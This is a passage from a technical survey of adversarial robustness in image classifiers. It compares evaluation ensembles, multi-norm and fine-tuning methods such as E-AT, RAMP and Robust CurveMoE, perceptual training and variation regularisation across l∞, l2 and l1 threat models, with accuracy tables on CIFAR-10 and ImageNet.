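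At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the new ensembles mostly give results close to AutoAttack's. On the four l2-trained CIFAR-10 models, the l2 accuracies from the two methods agree to within 0.1 points. On l∞-trained models, however, AutoAttack tends to overstate l2 accuracy, by up to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 4.8 on ImageNet, where the test radius was 3. All ten ImageNet models were l∞-trained, and the largest ensemble found lower l2 accuracy than AutoAttack for every one of them, in one case 15.5% instead of 20.3%. Published figures for transfer from l∞ to l2 on ImageNet may therefore be a few points too high, at least at large radii. In l1 the differences were smaller and went both ways.

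The curves also show that rankings depend on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. At the standard radius, ε2 = 0.5, an l∞-trained model kept 70.3% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one of Maini and colleagues' networks trained on all three norms, but the order reversed at larger radii. Testing only at the standard radius would therefore make l∞ training seem to give better l2 robustness than training that included l2 attacks.

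To rank models without choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index, or DOI. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the pool:

$$\text{DOI} = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho^{*}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}$$

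Here ρ* is the curve of the imaginary model, and ε_max is the radius at which it reaches zero. Two of the CIFAR-10 models make a good test of transfer, because Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained both on the same ResNet-18 design, one in l∞ and one in l2:

| Test | l∞-trained | l2-trained | l∞-trained as a share of l2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 accuracy at 0.5 | 65.3% | 77.1% | 85% |
| l2 DOI | 56.4 | 82.0 | 69% |
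| l1 accuracy at 12 | 4.4% | 43.6% | 10% |
| l1 DOI | 24.2 | 64.1 | 38% |

At the customary radii, l∞ training seems to transfer very well to l2 and hardly at all to l1. Over the whole curves, transfer to l2 is worse and transfer to l1 is better, so the contrast is smaller. The l2 radius of 0.5 is mild enough for both models to do well, while the l1 radius of 12 is severe enough to defeat the l∞-trained model almost completely. The customary radii therefore account for part of the difference between the two norms, but transfer to l1 is clearly worse by either measure.

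DOI counts all radii equally up to the point where even the imaginary model fails on every image. A few very robust images can extend that range to perturbations that are no longer small, and withstanding them still raises a model's score. Adding a stronger model to the pool also changes the index. All the attacks in the ensembles rely on gradients, so a gradient-free test such as Square Attack is still necessary for networks like the one with misleading gradients.

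## Training on several norms and brief fine-tuning, 2019 to 2026

l∞ training leaves a gap in l1 because it includes no l1 attacks, and the obvious remedy is to add some. This works, and it works quickly. A few epochs (passes through the training images) can turn an l∞-trained network into one with substantial robustness in all three norms. The price is some l∞ robustness, usually some clean accuracy and, with some methods, up to three times the computing time.

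### Five ways to combine the attacks

Later papers call Tramèr and Boneh's two versions of multi-norm training MAX (train on the worst of the three attacks for each image) and AVG (train on all three):

$$\text{MAX:}\;\; \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{AVG:}\;\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

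MAX trains the model against an attacker who picks the worst norm for each image, and union accuracy measures robustness to that same attacker. AVG trains on all three attacks instead of discarding two. Both methods run all three attacks on every image, so they take about three times as long as training on one norm.

Maini and colleagues merged the l∞, l1 and l2 attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes the gradient once, tries the usual attack step for each norm, and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. Trying all three adds only forward passes through the network, so training with MSD takes about twice as much compute as single-norm training.

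Madaan and colleagues' stochastic adversarial training (SAT) draws one norm at random for each batch of images and attacks only in that norm, so it takes no more compute than ordinary adversarial training. The multi-norm algorithm in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also draws one norm per batch.

Croce and Hein's extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) likewise uses one norm per batch, but only l∞ or l1. It leaves out l2 because of the convex-hull result, which suggests that robustness in l∞ and l1 brings l2 robustness with it. In long training runs, choosing between the two norms at random works well. For short runs, E-AT favours the norm in which the network is weaker, and attacks in norm p with probability

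$$P(p) = \frac{e_p}{e_1 + e_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\}$$

Here e_p is the network's average error so far in the epoch on batches attacked in norm p, so the rule needs no extra attacks. If the errors were about 92% in l1 and 52% in l∞, as they are for an l∞-trained ResNet-18 on test images, E-AT would use l1 attacks on 64% of batches, and fewer as the l1 error fell. An l∞-trained network reaches a union accuracy of 42.2% with or without the rule. For an l1-trained network, the rule raises union accuracy from 39.6% to 40.3%.

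### Leaving out l2

Croce and Hein recorded which norm produced the highest loss during MAX training on CIFAR-10. It was usually l∞. The l1 attack produced the highest loss a quarter to a third as often, and the l2 attack almost never did. At these radii, a third of the attacks MAX runs therefore produce l2 examples that it hardly ever trains on.

They tested the convex-hull result by fine-tuning networks at different l∞ and l1 radii. The networks had similar l2 robustness, which supports the same conclusion. But they kept the hull radius (the l2 radius that the result predicts) the same, so the experiment did not test whether l2 robustness increases with it.

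Training runs in which the hull radius is smaller than the l2 test radius are more informative. Croce and Hein ran one on MNIST, and Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, ran two on CIFAR-10. The last column gives a comparison network whose training included l2 attacks:

| Dataset and radii (ε∞, ε2, ε1) | Hull radius | l2 accuracy, E-AT | l2 accuracy, trained on all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 0.61 | 66.4% | 66.0% (MAX) |
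| CIFAR-10: 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 0.31 | 64.1% | 63.6% (MAX) |
| CIFAR-10: 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 0.61 | 25.5% | 35.7% (MAX) |
| MNIST: 0.3, 2, 10 | 1.7 | 56.4% | 65.7% (SAT) |

When the l2 radius is 1.5, well beyond the hull radius, leaving l2 attacks out of training lowers l2 accuracy by ten points. On MNIST it lowers accuracy by nine points, although the hull radius is only slightly too small. The hull radius is also too small in the second row, but E-AT loses no accuracy there, probably because l1 training alone transfers well to l2. The hull radius is thus a useful guide to when l2 attacks are unnecessary, but a small hull radius doesn't always mean they are needed.

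Croce and Hein got around the problem on MNIST by fine-tuning an l2-trained network with E-AT at larger radii, 0.33 in l∞ and 14 in l1, which raised the hull radius to 2.16. After five epochs, the network's union accuracy was 56.2% at the usual test radii, compared with 50.6% for E-AT from scratch and 53.9% for SAT. Training from scratch at the larger radii gave worse results, perhaps because the task was too hard for an untrained network.

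### The price in accuracy and time

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with each method, at the usual radii:

| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
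| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Compared with l∞ training, the five methods lose 2 to 7 points of accuracy in l∞ but gain 42 to 48 in l1 and 6 to 9 in l2. MAX has the highest union accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy, while AVG and SAT keep their clean accuracy but lose the most in l∞. The l∞-trained network's 48.1% accuracy in l∞ is a rough ceiling for union accuracy. MAX falls about four points short of it, which is close to the lower end of Tramèr and Boneh's estimate that robustness to several perturbation types usually adds 5 to 10% error.

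E-AT's union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than MAX's, but it takes about a third of the time. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the gap is one point (46.4% against 47.4%), and E-AT takes 921 seconds per epoch compared with 2,479 for MAX.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Croce and Hein trained SAT and E-AT with APGD, including their stronger l1 attack, but trained AVG, MAX and MSD with ordinary PGD and the older l1 attack SLIDE. The weaker l1 attack may partly explain the lower l1 accuracies of MAX and MSD. The difference in attacks matters less for union accuracy, which is limited by l∞ accuracy in every multi-norm row.

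### Fine-tuning l∞-trained networks

All five methods also work for briefly fine-tuning a trained network. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an l∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with each method, which raised union accuracy from 7.7% to between 40.6% (AVG) and 42.6% (MSD). E-AT reached 42.2% in eight minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the usual 80 epochs from scratch take about three and a half hours. The starting network needs that much training too, but anyone can download l∞-trained networks.

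They then applied E-AT to public l∞-trained networks, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, where the radii were 4/255, 2 and 255. WideResNet-70-16 is a very large network that Gowal and colleagues had trained with extra images:

| Network | Stage | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | before | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| | after | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
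| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | before | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| | after | 91.6% | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | before | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | after | 58.0% | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | before | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| | after | 68.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |

The ResNet-18 gains 41 points in l1 and loses 3.8 in l∞. The WideResNet-70-16 gains 50 points in l1 but loses 11.3 in l∞, the largest loss among the l∞-trained networks tested. Although E-AT uses no l2 attacks, the WideResNet's l2 accuracy rises to 78.2%, only 3.5 points below that of a network of the same design trained on l2 from the start.

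Most of the gain in l1 robustness comes in the first epoch of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy against l1 attacks rose from 5.0% to 47.2% after one epoch and to 49.2% after three. Longer fine-tuning mainly restores clean accuracy. After 15 epochs, the ResNet-18 had 84.6% clean accuracy, slightly more than before fine-tuning, and 52.1% robust accuracy against l1 attacks, but its l∞ robust accuracy was still 3.2 points below where it had started. The lasting loss on CIFAR-10 is therefore in l∞ robustness. On ImageNet, the four l∞-trained networks also lost between 3.8 and 8.1 points of clean accuracy after one epoch of fine-tuning.

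The time saving is also smaller on ImageNet. Croce and Hein used five attack steps there for l∞ but 15 for l1, where the search is harder. An epoch of E-AT took 13.5 hours, compared with about 6 for l∞ training and 20 for l1 training.

Fine-tuning can also start from networks trained in other norms. The l2-trained WideResNet-70-16 reached a union accuracy of 49.7%, and an l1-trained ResNet-18 reached 40.1%. A ResNet-50 trained against a learned measure of perceptual distance, which is not a norm on pixels, rose from 27.7% to 42.3%. On CIFAR-10, an l∞-trained start gives the best union accuracy because l∞ is the hardest of the three tests. On ImageNet at ε1 = 255, l1 is the hardest, and an l2-trained ResNet-50 reached 23.1%, compared with 21.7% for the l∞-trained one from the same group.

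### Switching to a single other norm

A defender who cares only about l1 or l2 can fine-tune on that norm alone. Croce and Hein did this for three epochs with two versions of WideResNet-70-16, one trained in l∞ and the other in l2:

| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| l∞, then l2 | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| l∞, then l1 | 92.4% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
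| l2 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| l2, then l∞ | 92.3% | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |
| l2, then l1 | 92.8% | 29.2% | 75.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning the l∞-trained network on l1 gave 70.2% accuracy against l1 attacks, almost ten points more than the previous best on CIFAR-10, which came from a much smaller network trained without extra data. It also cut l∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%. E-AT kept l∞ accuracy at 54.3% but reached only 58.3% in l1.

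Fine-tuning on l2 also raised l1 accuracy, from 8.1% to 34.0%, without using any l1 attacks. The l2-trained network has almost the same l1 accuracy, so the gain probably comes from the partial transfer that l2 training always gives. The effect was weaker on ImageNet at ε1 = 255, where l2 fine-tuning raised the l1 accuracy of XCiT-S from 2.7% to 9.5%.

In most of these rows, robustness in each norm depends far more on the last norm the network was trained on than on the first. The two networks that ended with l1 training differ by less than five points in every norm. However, some robustness from earlier training can remain. An l1-trained ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein fine-tuned on l∞ still had 25.4% accuracy in l1, compared with 7.7% for a ResNet-18 trained only on l∞.

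### What fast adaptation suggests about the features

Three epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, or about 1,200 weight updates, raised l1 accuracy by 41 points, so the l∞-trained network probably already had much of what l1 robustness requires. A control experiment by Croce and Hein supports this. They applied the same three epochs of E-AT to a ResNet-18 with no prior adversarial training. Its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6% and its union accuracy reached only 29.8%, compared with 82.3% and 41.2% for the l∞-trained network in the same experiment.

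One possible explanation is that l∞ training produces features that are useful against any small perturbation but gives a few pixels too much influence, and that fine-tuning mainly works by reducing this influence. This can happen in a linear classifier. In the earlier example of 400 equal weights and one large one, removing the large weight restores l1 robustness without changing the others.

The fine-tuning results do not establish this explanation. To test it, researchers could freeze the early layers, which compute the features, and retrain only the last ones. Croce and Hein instead used the same set-up as in full training, apart from the learning-rate schedule, and small networks did best when fine-tuning began at the learning rate used for full training. The features could therefore have changed a good deal. Some of the advantage of l∞ training may also be a head start, since the ordinary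 network partly catches up during fine-tuning. After 15 epochs its union accuracy was 40.0%, against 43.2% for the l∞-trained start, although its clean accuracy was still almost nine points lower.

Networks adapt quickly to other norms, but the conflict between the norms is substantial. Every l∞-trained network lost accuracy against l∞ attacks when fine-tuned on other norms, and three epochs of fine-tuning on l1 attacks alone removed nearly half of it.

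### RAMP

Jiang and Singh designed their method, RAMP, to limit that loss. They fine-tuned an l∞-trained network on l1 attacks and found that l∞ accuracy on the training images dropped sharply after one epoch. Fine-tuning with E-AT also reduced it a lot. Jiang and Singh describe the problem as a distribution shift: attacks in each norm turn the training images into a different set of images, and learning one set makes the network worse on the others. This mostly restates the trade-off, because it leaves out why the sets should need different features.

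They identify the two norms that conflict most by comparing the volumes of the balls and taking the two largest. They say these are l∞ and l1 at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. But by the standard volume formulas, the l2 ball of radius 0.5 is more than 10⁷⁰⁰ times as large as the l1 ball of radius 12 in 3,072 dimensions, so their rule would select l∞ and l2. Their choice of l∞ and l1 is still the sensible one, because robustness transfers poorly between these norms and MAX rarely trains on l2 examples.

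RAMP attacks each image in both norms of the pair. It trains on the worse of the two results, as MAX does, and adds a second term for the images that the network still classifies correctly under the l∞ attack:

$$L_{\text{RAMP}} = L_{\max} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct under } l_\infty} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty(x_i)\,\|\,p_1(x_i)\big)$$

Here p∞ and p1 are the network's class probabilities for the l∞ and l1 attacked versions of an image, n is the number of images in the sum, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The term encourages the network to give the l1 version the same probabilities as the l∞ version, so that it classifies the same images correctly under both attacks.

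When training from scratch, RAMP also tries to recover clean accuracy. In each epoch it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images. It then discards the clean update in any layer where it points away from the adversarial update, and averages what remains with the adversarial update.

RAMP's advantage depends on the setting. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%. Croce and Hein had reported 44.0% for MAX, and the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. At a lower λ, RAMP matched MAX at 44.0% with 1.7 points more clean accuracy. An epoch of RAMP took 157 seconds, compared with 219 for MAX and 78 for E-AT on the same hardware.

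Fine-tuning WideResNet-70-16 shows the pairing term's intended effect more clearly. RAMP and E-AT ended with nearly the same accuracy in l∞ (54.7% and 54.4%) and in l1 (57.9% and 58.0%), but RAMP's union accuracy was 53.3% and E-AT's was 51.6%. With RAMP, more of the images that withstood one attack also withstood the other. On ImageNet, RAMP raised XCiT-S's union accuracy to 29.1%, mainly by increasing l1 accuracy, the lower of the two, at the expense of l∞ accuracy.

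### S2O and Robust CurveMoE

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights, which it estimates from the activations of the last layer. The penalty comes from a bound on how much higher a network's robust error can be on new images than on training images. It is not specific to multi-norm training, and it lengthens an epoch of ordinary adversarial training by about 20%.

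They added it to RAMP on a ResNet-18 and tested two sets of radii. Union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 1.5 and ε1 = 12. RAMP's union accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs at the usual radii, so confirming gains of this size requires repeated runs.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, give up the idea that one set of weights must serve all norms. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which some layers exist in several versions and a small router chooses one version for each image. They build it in stages:

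1. Train one network on l1 attacks and another on l∞ attacks.
2. Connect the two sets of weights, θ1 and θ∞, by a curve, φ(t) = (1−t)²θ1 + 2t(1−t)ω + t²θ∞, and use MSD to train the bend ω so that networks along the whole curve are robust.
3. Discard points on the curve whose accuracy in their weakest norm is more than two points below the best available. From the rest, choose the best network for clean images and for each norm.
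4. Give the three most sensitive layers four versions each, taken from those networks, share all other layers, and fine-tune the versions and the routers.

On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-28-10 built this way had a union accuracy of 18.2% at the usual CIFAR radii, compared with 15.2% for MSD and 15.9% for an earlier method that uses a single network from such a curve. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a small transformer and radii of 4/255, 2 and 75, this approach reached 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD and 37.5% for the single-network method.

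Zhang and Wang's stress test weakens the first of these results. It uses an l∞ attack that tries to steer the router to the l1 version of a layer and fool that version at the same time. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.6% under this attack, compared with 19.7% under the l∞ AutoAttack. The model's true union accuracy is therefore at most 14.6%, lower than that of both methods it seemed to beat. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy under the router attack was 38.2%, so the model may still have a small lead. With a looser rule in the third stage, accuracy was 47.5% under AutoAttack but 15.7% under the router attack. AutoAttack was not designed for models with routers and can badly overstate their robustness.

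### Comparing the union accuracies

Most of these numbers cannot be ranked against each other:

| Method | Dataset and network | ε∞, ε2, ε1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 42.4% |
| RAMP | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 44.6% |
| RAMP with S2O | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 59.9% |
| RAMP with S2O | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 37.5% |
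| RAMP, fine-tuned | ImageNet, XCiT-S | 4/255, 2, 255 | 29.1% |
| Robust CurveMoE | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 18.2% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 100 ImageNet classes, ViT-Tiny | 4/255, 2, 75 | 39.7% |

S2O's 59.9% is higher than RAMP's 44.6% because S2O's l∞ radius is a quarter as large. At equal radii, S2O adds less than a percentage point. Robust CurveMoE's 39.7% comes from a test with a tenth as many classes as full ImageNet and a mild l1 radius. At that radius, l1 was the easiest norm (67.6%), whereas it was the hardest in the RAMP test on ImageNet.

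Results can differ between papers even when the method, network and radii are the same. Croce and Hein reported 26.7% for XCiT-S after E-AT, but Jiang and Singh measured 23.4% when they repeated it with different training settings. On that network, RAMP beats the repeated result by 5.7 points and the original by 2.4. On the ResNet-50, RAMP's 20.9% is higher than the repeated E-AT result of 17.8% but lower than the original 21.7%.

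The meaning of "union" also varies between papers. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of l∞ and l2 accuracy and does not test l1. By that definition, the ResNet-18 trained only on l∞ would score 53.9%, but its accuracy against the attacks of all three norms is 6.3%.

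## Training objectives designed for unseen attacks, 2020 to 2026

Multi-norm training requires the defender to know which norms an attacker will use. Other researchers have changed the training objective, hoping to make models robust to attacks not used in training. To show transfer from l∞, such a method has to raise l2 or l1 accuracy without training on l2 or l1 attacks. Some recent defences cannot be tested this way. The defence in *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026), for example, processes images differently according to the frequency pattern of the suspected attack, but it is trained on l∞ and l2 attacks together.

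### Refusing doubtful images

Ordinary adversarial training makes a network confident in the correct class everywhere in the l∞ ball. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspected that this is why the robustness ends at the ball's edge. Low confidence can continue beyond the edge in every direction, but high confidence in one class cannot, because some directions lead to images of other classes. Their method therefore trains the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, and rejects images on which the network's confidence is low.

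Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, the attack looks for the l∞ perturbation that makes the network most confident in any wrong class. The network then learns a softened label, which mixes the correct class with an even spread over all K classes:

$$\tilde{y} = c(\delta)\, e_y + \big(1-c(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad c(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\Big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

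Here e_y puts all the probability on the correct class. With ρ = 10, the weight c is 0.35 at a tenth of the radius and 0.001 at half of it, so the network learns to give every class nearly equal probability over most of the ball. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, confidence also stayed low outside the ball, so a confidence threshold could reject attacks not used in training. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. With l∞ training alone, the method made fewer errors than ordinary adversarial training under l2, l1 and larger l∞ attacks, and it had higher clean accuracy.

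These scores are hard to compare with the others in this field because the model may refuse to answer, and an attack also fails if the model rejects the image. A model that rejected every perturbed image would have no robust errors, although it would not have recognised any of them. Rejection is good enough if a person can look at the rejected images, but it doesn't help if the system must answer or if the attacker only wants to stop it from answering.

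Some of the benefit also comes from rejection, which Stutz and colleagues note improves ordinary adversarially trained models too. A fair comparison therefore lets both models reject inputs. Their tests were thorough for the time, with seven attacks per norm and up to 50 restarts, but they predate the l1-APGD attack, so the l1 results may overstate robustness.

### Limiting a learned distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm. Their perceptual adversarial training limits how different two images look, as estimated by a neural network. The measure is LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both images through a convolutional network, normalises the activations in each layer, joins them into one long list φ and takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

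$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

In a user study, this distance tracked how visible people found seven kinds of adversarial perturbation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on attacks that stay within a fixed perceptual distance and tested them on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They counted an image only if the network classified it correctly under all five test attacks: l∞, l2, JPEG, one that shifts pixels slightly and one that changes colours. The perceptually trained network had 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for l2 training and 0.5% for l∞ training.

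None of the five attacks was an l1 attack. The l∞ and l2 attacks were also not very different from what the training covered, since Laidlaw and colleagues describe both balls as nearly contained in the set of imperceptible changes. The result is closer to training on a larger threat model than to transfer from a smaller one.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, give separate results for each attack. They adjusted the training radii so that the networks had similar clean accuracy, around 80% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet-100. The l2 test radii are twice the usual ones:

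| Training | CIFAR-10: l∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-10: l2, 1 | CIFAR-10: any ten pixels | ImageNet-100: l∞, 4/255 | ImageNet-100: l2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 53.4% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 13.2% |
| l2 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 63.3% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| Perceptual | 43.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| l2 penalty | 48.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 46.5% | 46.6% |

The l∞ and l2 figures come from plain PGD with 40 steps, so AutoAttack would probably give somewhat lower ones. The ten-pixel attack is the closest in the table to an l1 attack.

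Perceptual training does much better than l∞ training against l2 attacks, but not much better than l2 training. It does worse than l2 training in all three CIFAR-10 columns and about three points better in both ImageNet-100 columns. Its main advantage over l2 training is against other kinds of attack, such as the pixel-shifting attack on ImageNet-100, where it kept 34.5% accuracy and l2 training kept 16.6%.

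The last row of the table is Azizmalayeri and Rohban's own method. Its training attack has no fixed radius and instead maximises the loss minus a penalty on the l2 length of the perturbation:

$$\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \mu \|\delta\|_2$$

The attack makes large changes to images that the network confidently gets right and almost none to images that it confidently gets wrong. Azizmalayeri and Rohban also tried ordinary l∞ training with a radius that varied with the network's confidence. This did not improve l2 accuracy, which was 37.7%, compared with 38.5% with a fixed radius. Varying the size of the changes is therefore not enough to make l∞ training defend against l2 attacks, and the penalty method's good l2 results probably depend a lot on its use of the l2 length.

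### Does perceptual training help in l1?

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, doubt that perceptual training gives general robustness. Their l1 APGD attack, with a radius of 1,200, reduced accuracy to 0% on two of Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet-100 networks, one perceptually trained and one l2-trained.

That radius of 1,200 is far too large to show whether the perceptually trained network or the l2-trained one has more l1 robustness, because the test reduces both to zero. It is 16 times the 75 that Singh and colleagues used on ImageNet and nearly five times Croce and Hein's 255, and it lets an attacker turn 400 whole pixels from black to white. Liang and colleagues also measured the smallest l1 perturbation that fools a perceptually trained network, on a sample of fewer than 90 images. The median was about 390, so more than half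 of those images would have withstood the same search at 255. Both networks may well have useful l1 robustness at ordinary radii.

Their other argument is better. They measured how concentrated a perturbation is by the ratio ‖δ‖1/‖δ‖2, which is 1 when a single value changes and √d when all values change equally. Over 500 images, perceptual attacks gave ratios similar to those of l2 attacks. The mathematics suggests why. For a small perturbation,

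$$d(x, x+\delta) \approx \|J\delta\|_2$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. Laidlaw and colleagues use this approximation in one of their attacks. It makes the perceptual ball an l2 ball that has been stretched in the directions to which the feature network hardly responds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the l2 norm in the definition of d with an l1 norm, the perturbations took on a different pattern. Perceptual training is thus best thought of as a relative of l2 training, which fits the table above. There is no good reason to expect more l1 robustness from it than l2 training gives.

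Perceptual training also does not fully protect a network against attacks within its own threat model. Liang and colleagues attacked the perceptually trained network with a slower but more reliable solver, at the perceptual distance of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. The solver fooled the network on every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set, while the fast attack designed for training succeeded on at most 57% and often exceeded the distance limit. Robustness under one learned distance does not ensure robustness under another. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network had some resistance to attacks limited by LPIPS but was highly vulnerable to attacks limited by an adversarially robust version of LPIPS.

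### Variation regularisation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, kept the l∞ ball for training but changed the training objective. They called the threat model used in training the source, S, and the attacker's real threat model the target, T. The target always contains the source, so they tested l2 robustness on the union of the l∞ and l2 balls.

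They treat a classifier as a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier g. The variation of h over a threat model N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

Low variation over the target limits how much damage the extra attacks can do. Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses in the two threat models. Suppose that the loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the network's output, and that g's output changes by at most σ for each unit of change in the features. Then

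$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

The proof compares the most damaging version of an image in T with the most damaging one in S. Both lie in T, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition of V. Multiplying this distance by σ and ρ gives a limit on the difference in loss.

A defender who doesn't know T cannot measure V(h,T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which is zero at zero, never decreases, and satisfies V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor that the architecture can produce. If such a function exists, lowering the variation over the source also lowers the limit for the target. This leads to their training objective, which adds the source variation to the usual adversarial loss:

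$$\min_{g,h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L\big(g(h(x')), y_i\big) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

To compute the second term, PGD starts from two random points in the l∞ ball and moves both to increase the distance between their features. Training then takes up to three times as much computation. In the main experiments, h is the whole network up to its output scores, so g is the identity function and σ is 1.

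### When the bound is informative

Dai and colleagues proved that for linear feature extractors of a suitable kind, a straight-line expansion function exists between norm balls. The slope of the line decides how useful it is, and a single linear score w·x is enough to show the difficulty with l1. Leaving aside the pixel range, its variation over each ball is

$$V_\infty = 2\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1, \qquad V_2 = 2\epsilon_2\|w\|_2, \qquad V_1 = 2\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$$

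At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, V2 can be up to 16 times V∞, and V1 up to 382 times. Both ratios are largest when only one weight is nonzero. With 3,072 equal weights, V1 is only an eighth of V∞. Penalising variation over the l∞ ball amounts to penalising ‖w‖1, which Demontis and colleagues linked to sparse weights. This penalty shrinks the weights but does not spread them evenly, and l1 robustness requires evenly spread weights.

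For real networks, Dai and colleagues estimated the slope from 315 snapshots of ResNet-18s during l∞ training on CIFAR-10. Going from an l∞ radius of 8/255 to 16/255, the slope was 1.72. Adding an l2 ball of radius 0.5 to the source gave a slope of 1.00, meaning that the l2 ball never had the larger variation. They did not estimate a slope for l1. The slopes give these limits on the loss, where ρ is √2:

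| Network | Target | Source loss | Limit on target loss | Measured target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞-trained | l∞, 16/255 | 0.93 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| l∞-trained | l∞, 8/255, or l2, 0.5 | 0.93 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| With variation regularisation | l∞, 16/255 | 1.26 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| With variation regularisation | l∞, 8/255, or l2, 0.5 | 1.26 | 2.64 | 1.27 |

A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Every limit in the table is higher, so none guarantees better performance than guessing. For the regularised network in the last row, the variation would have to fall from 0.98 to about 0.74 to bring the limit below 2.30, assuming the source loss did not rise.

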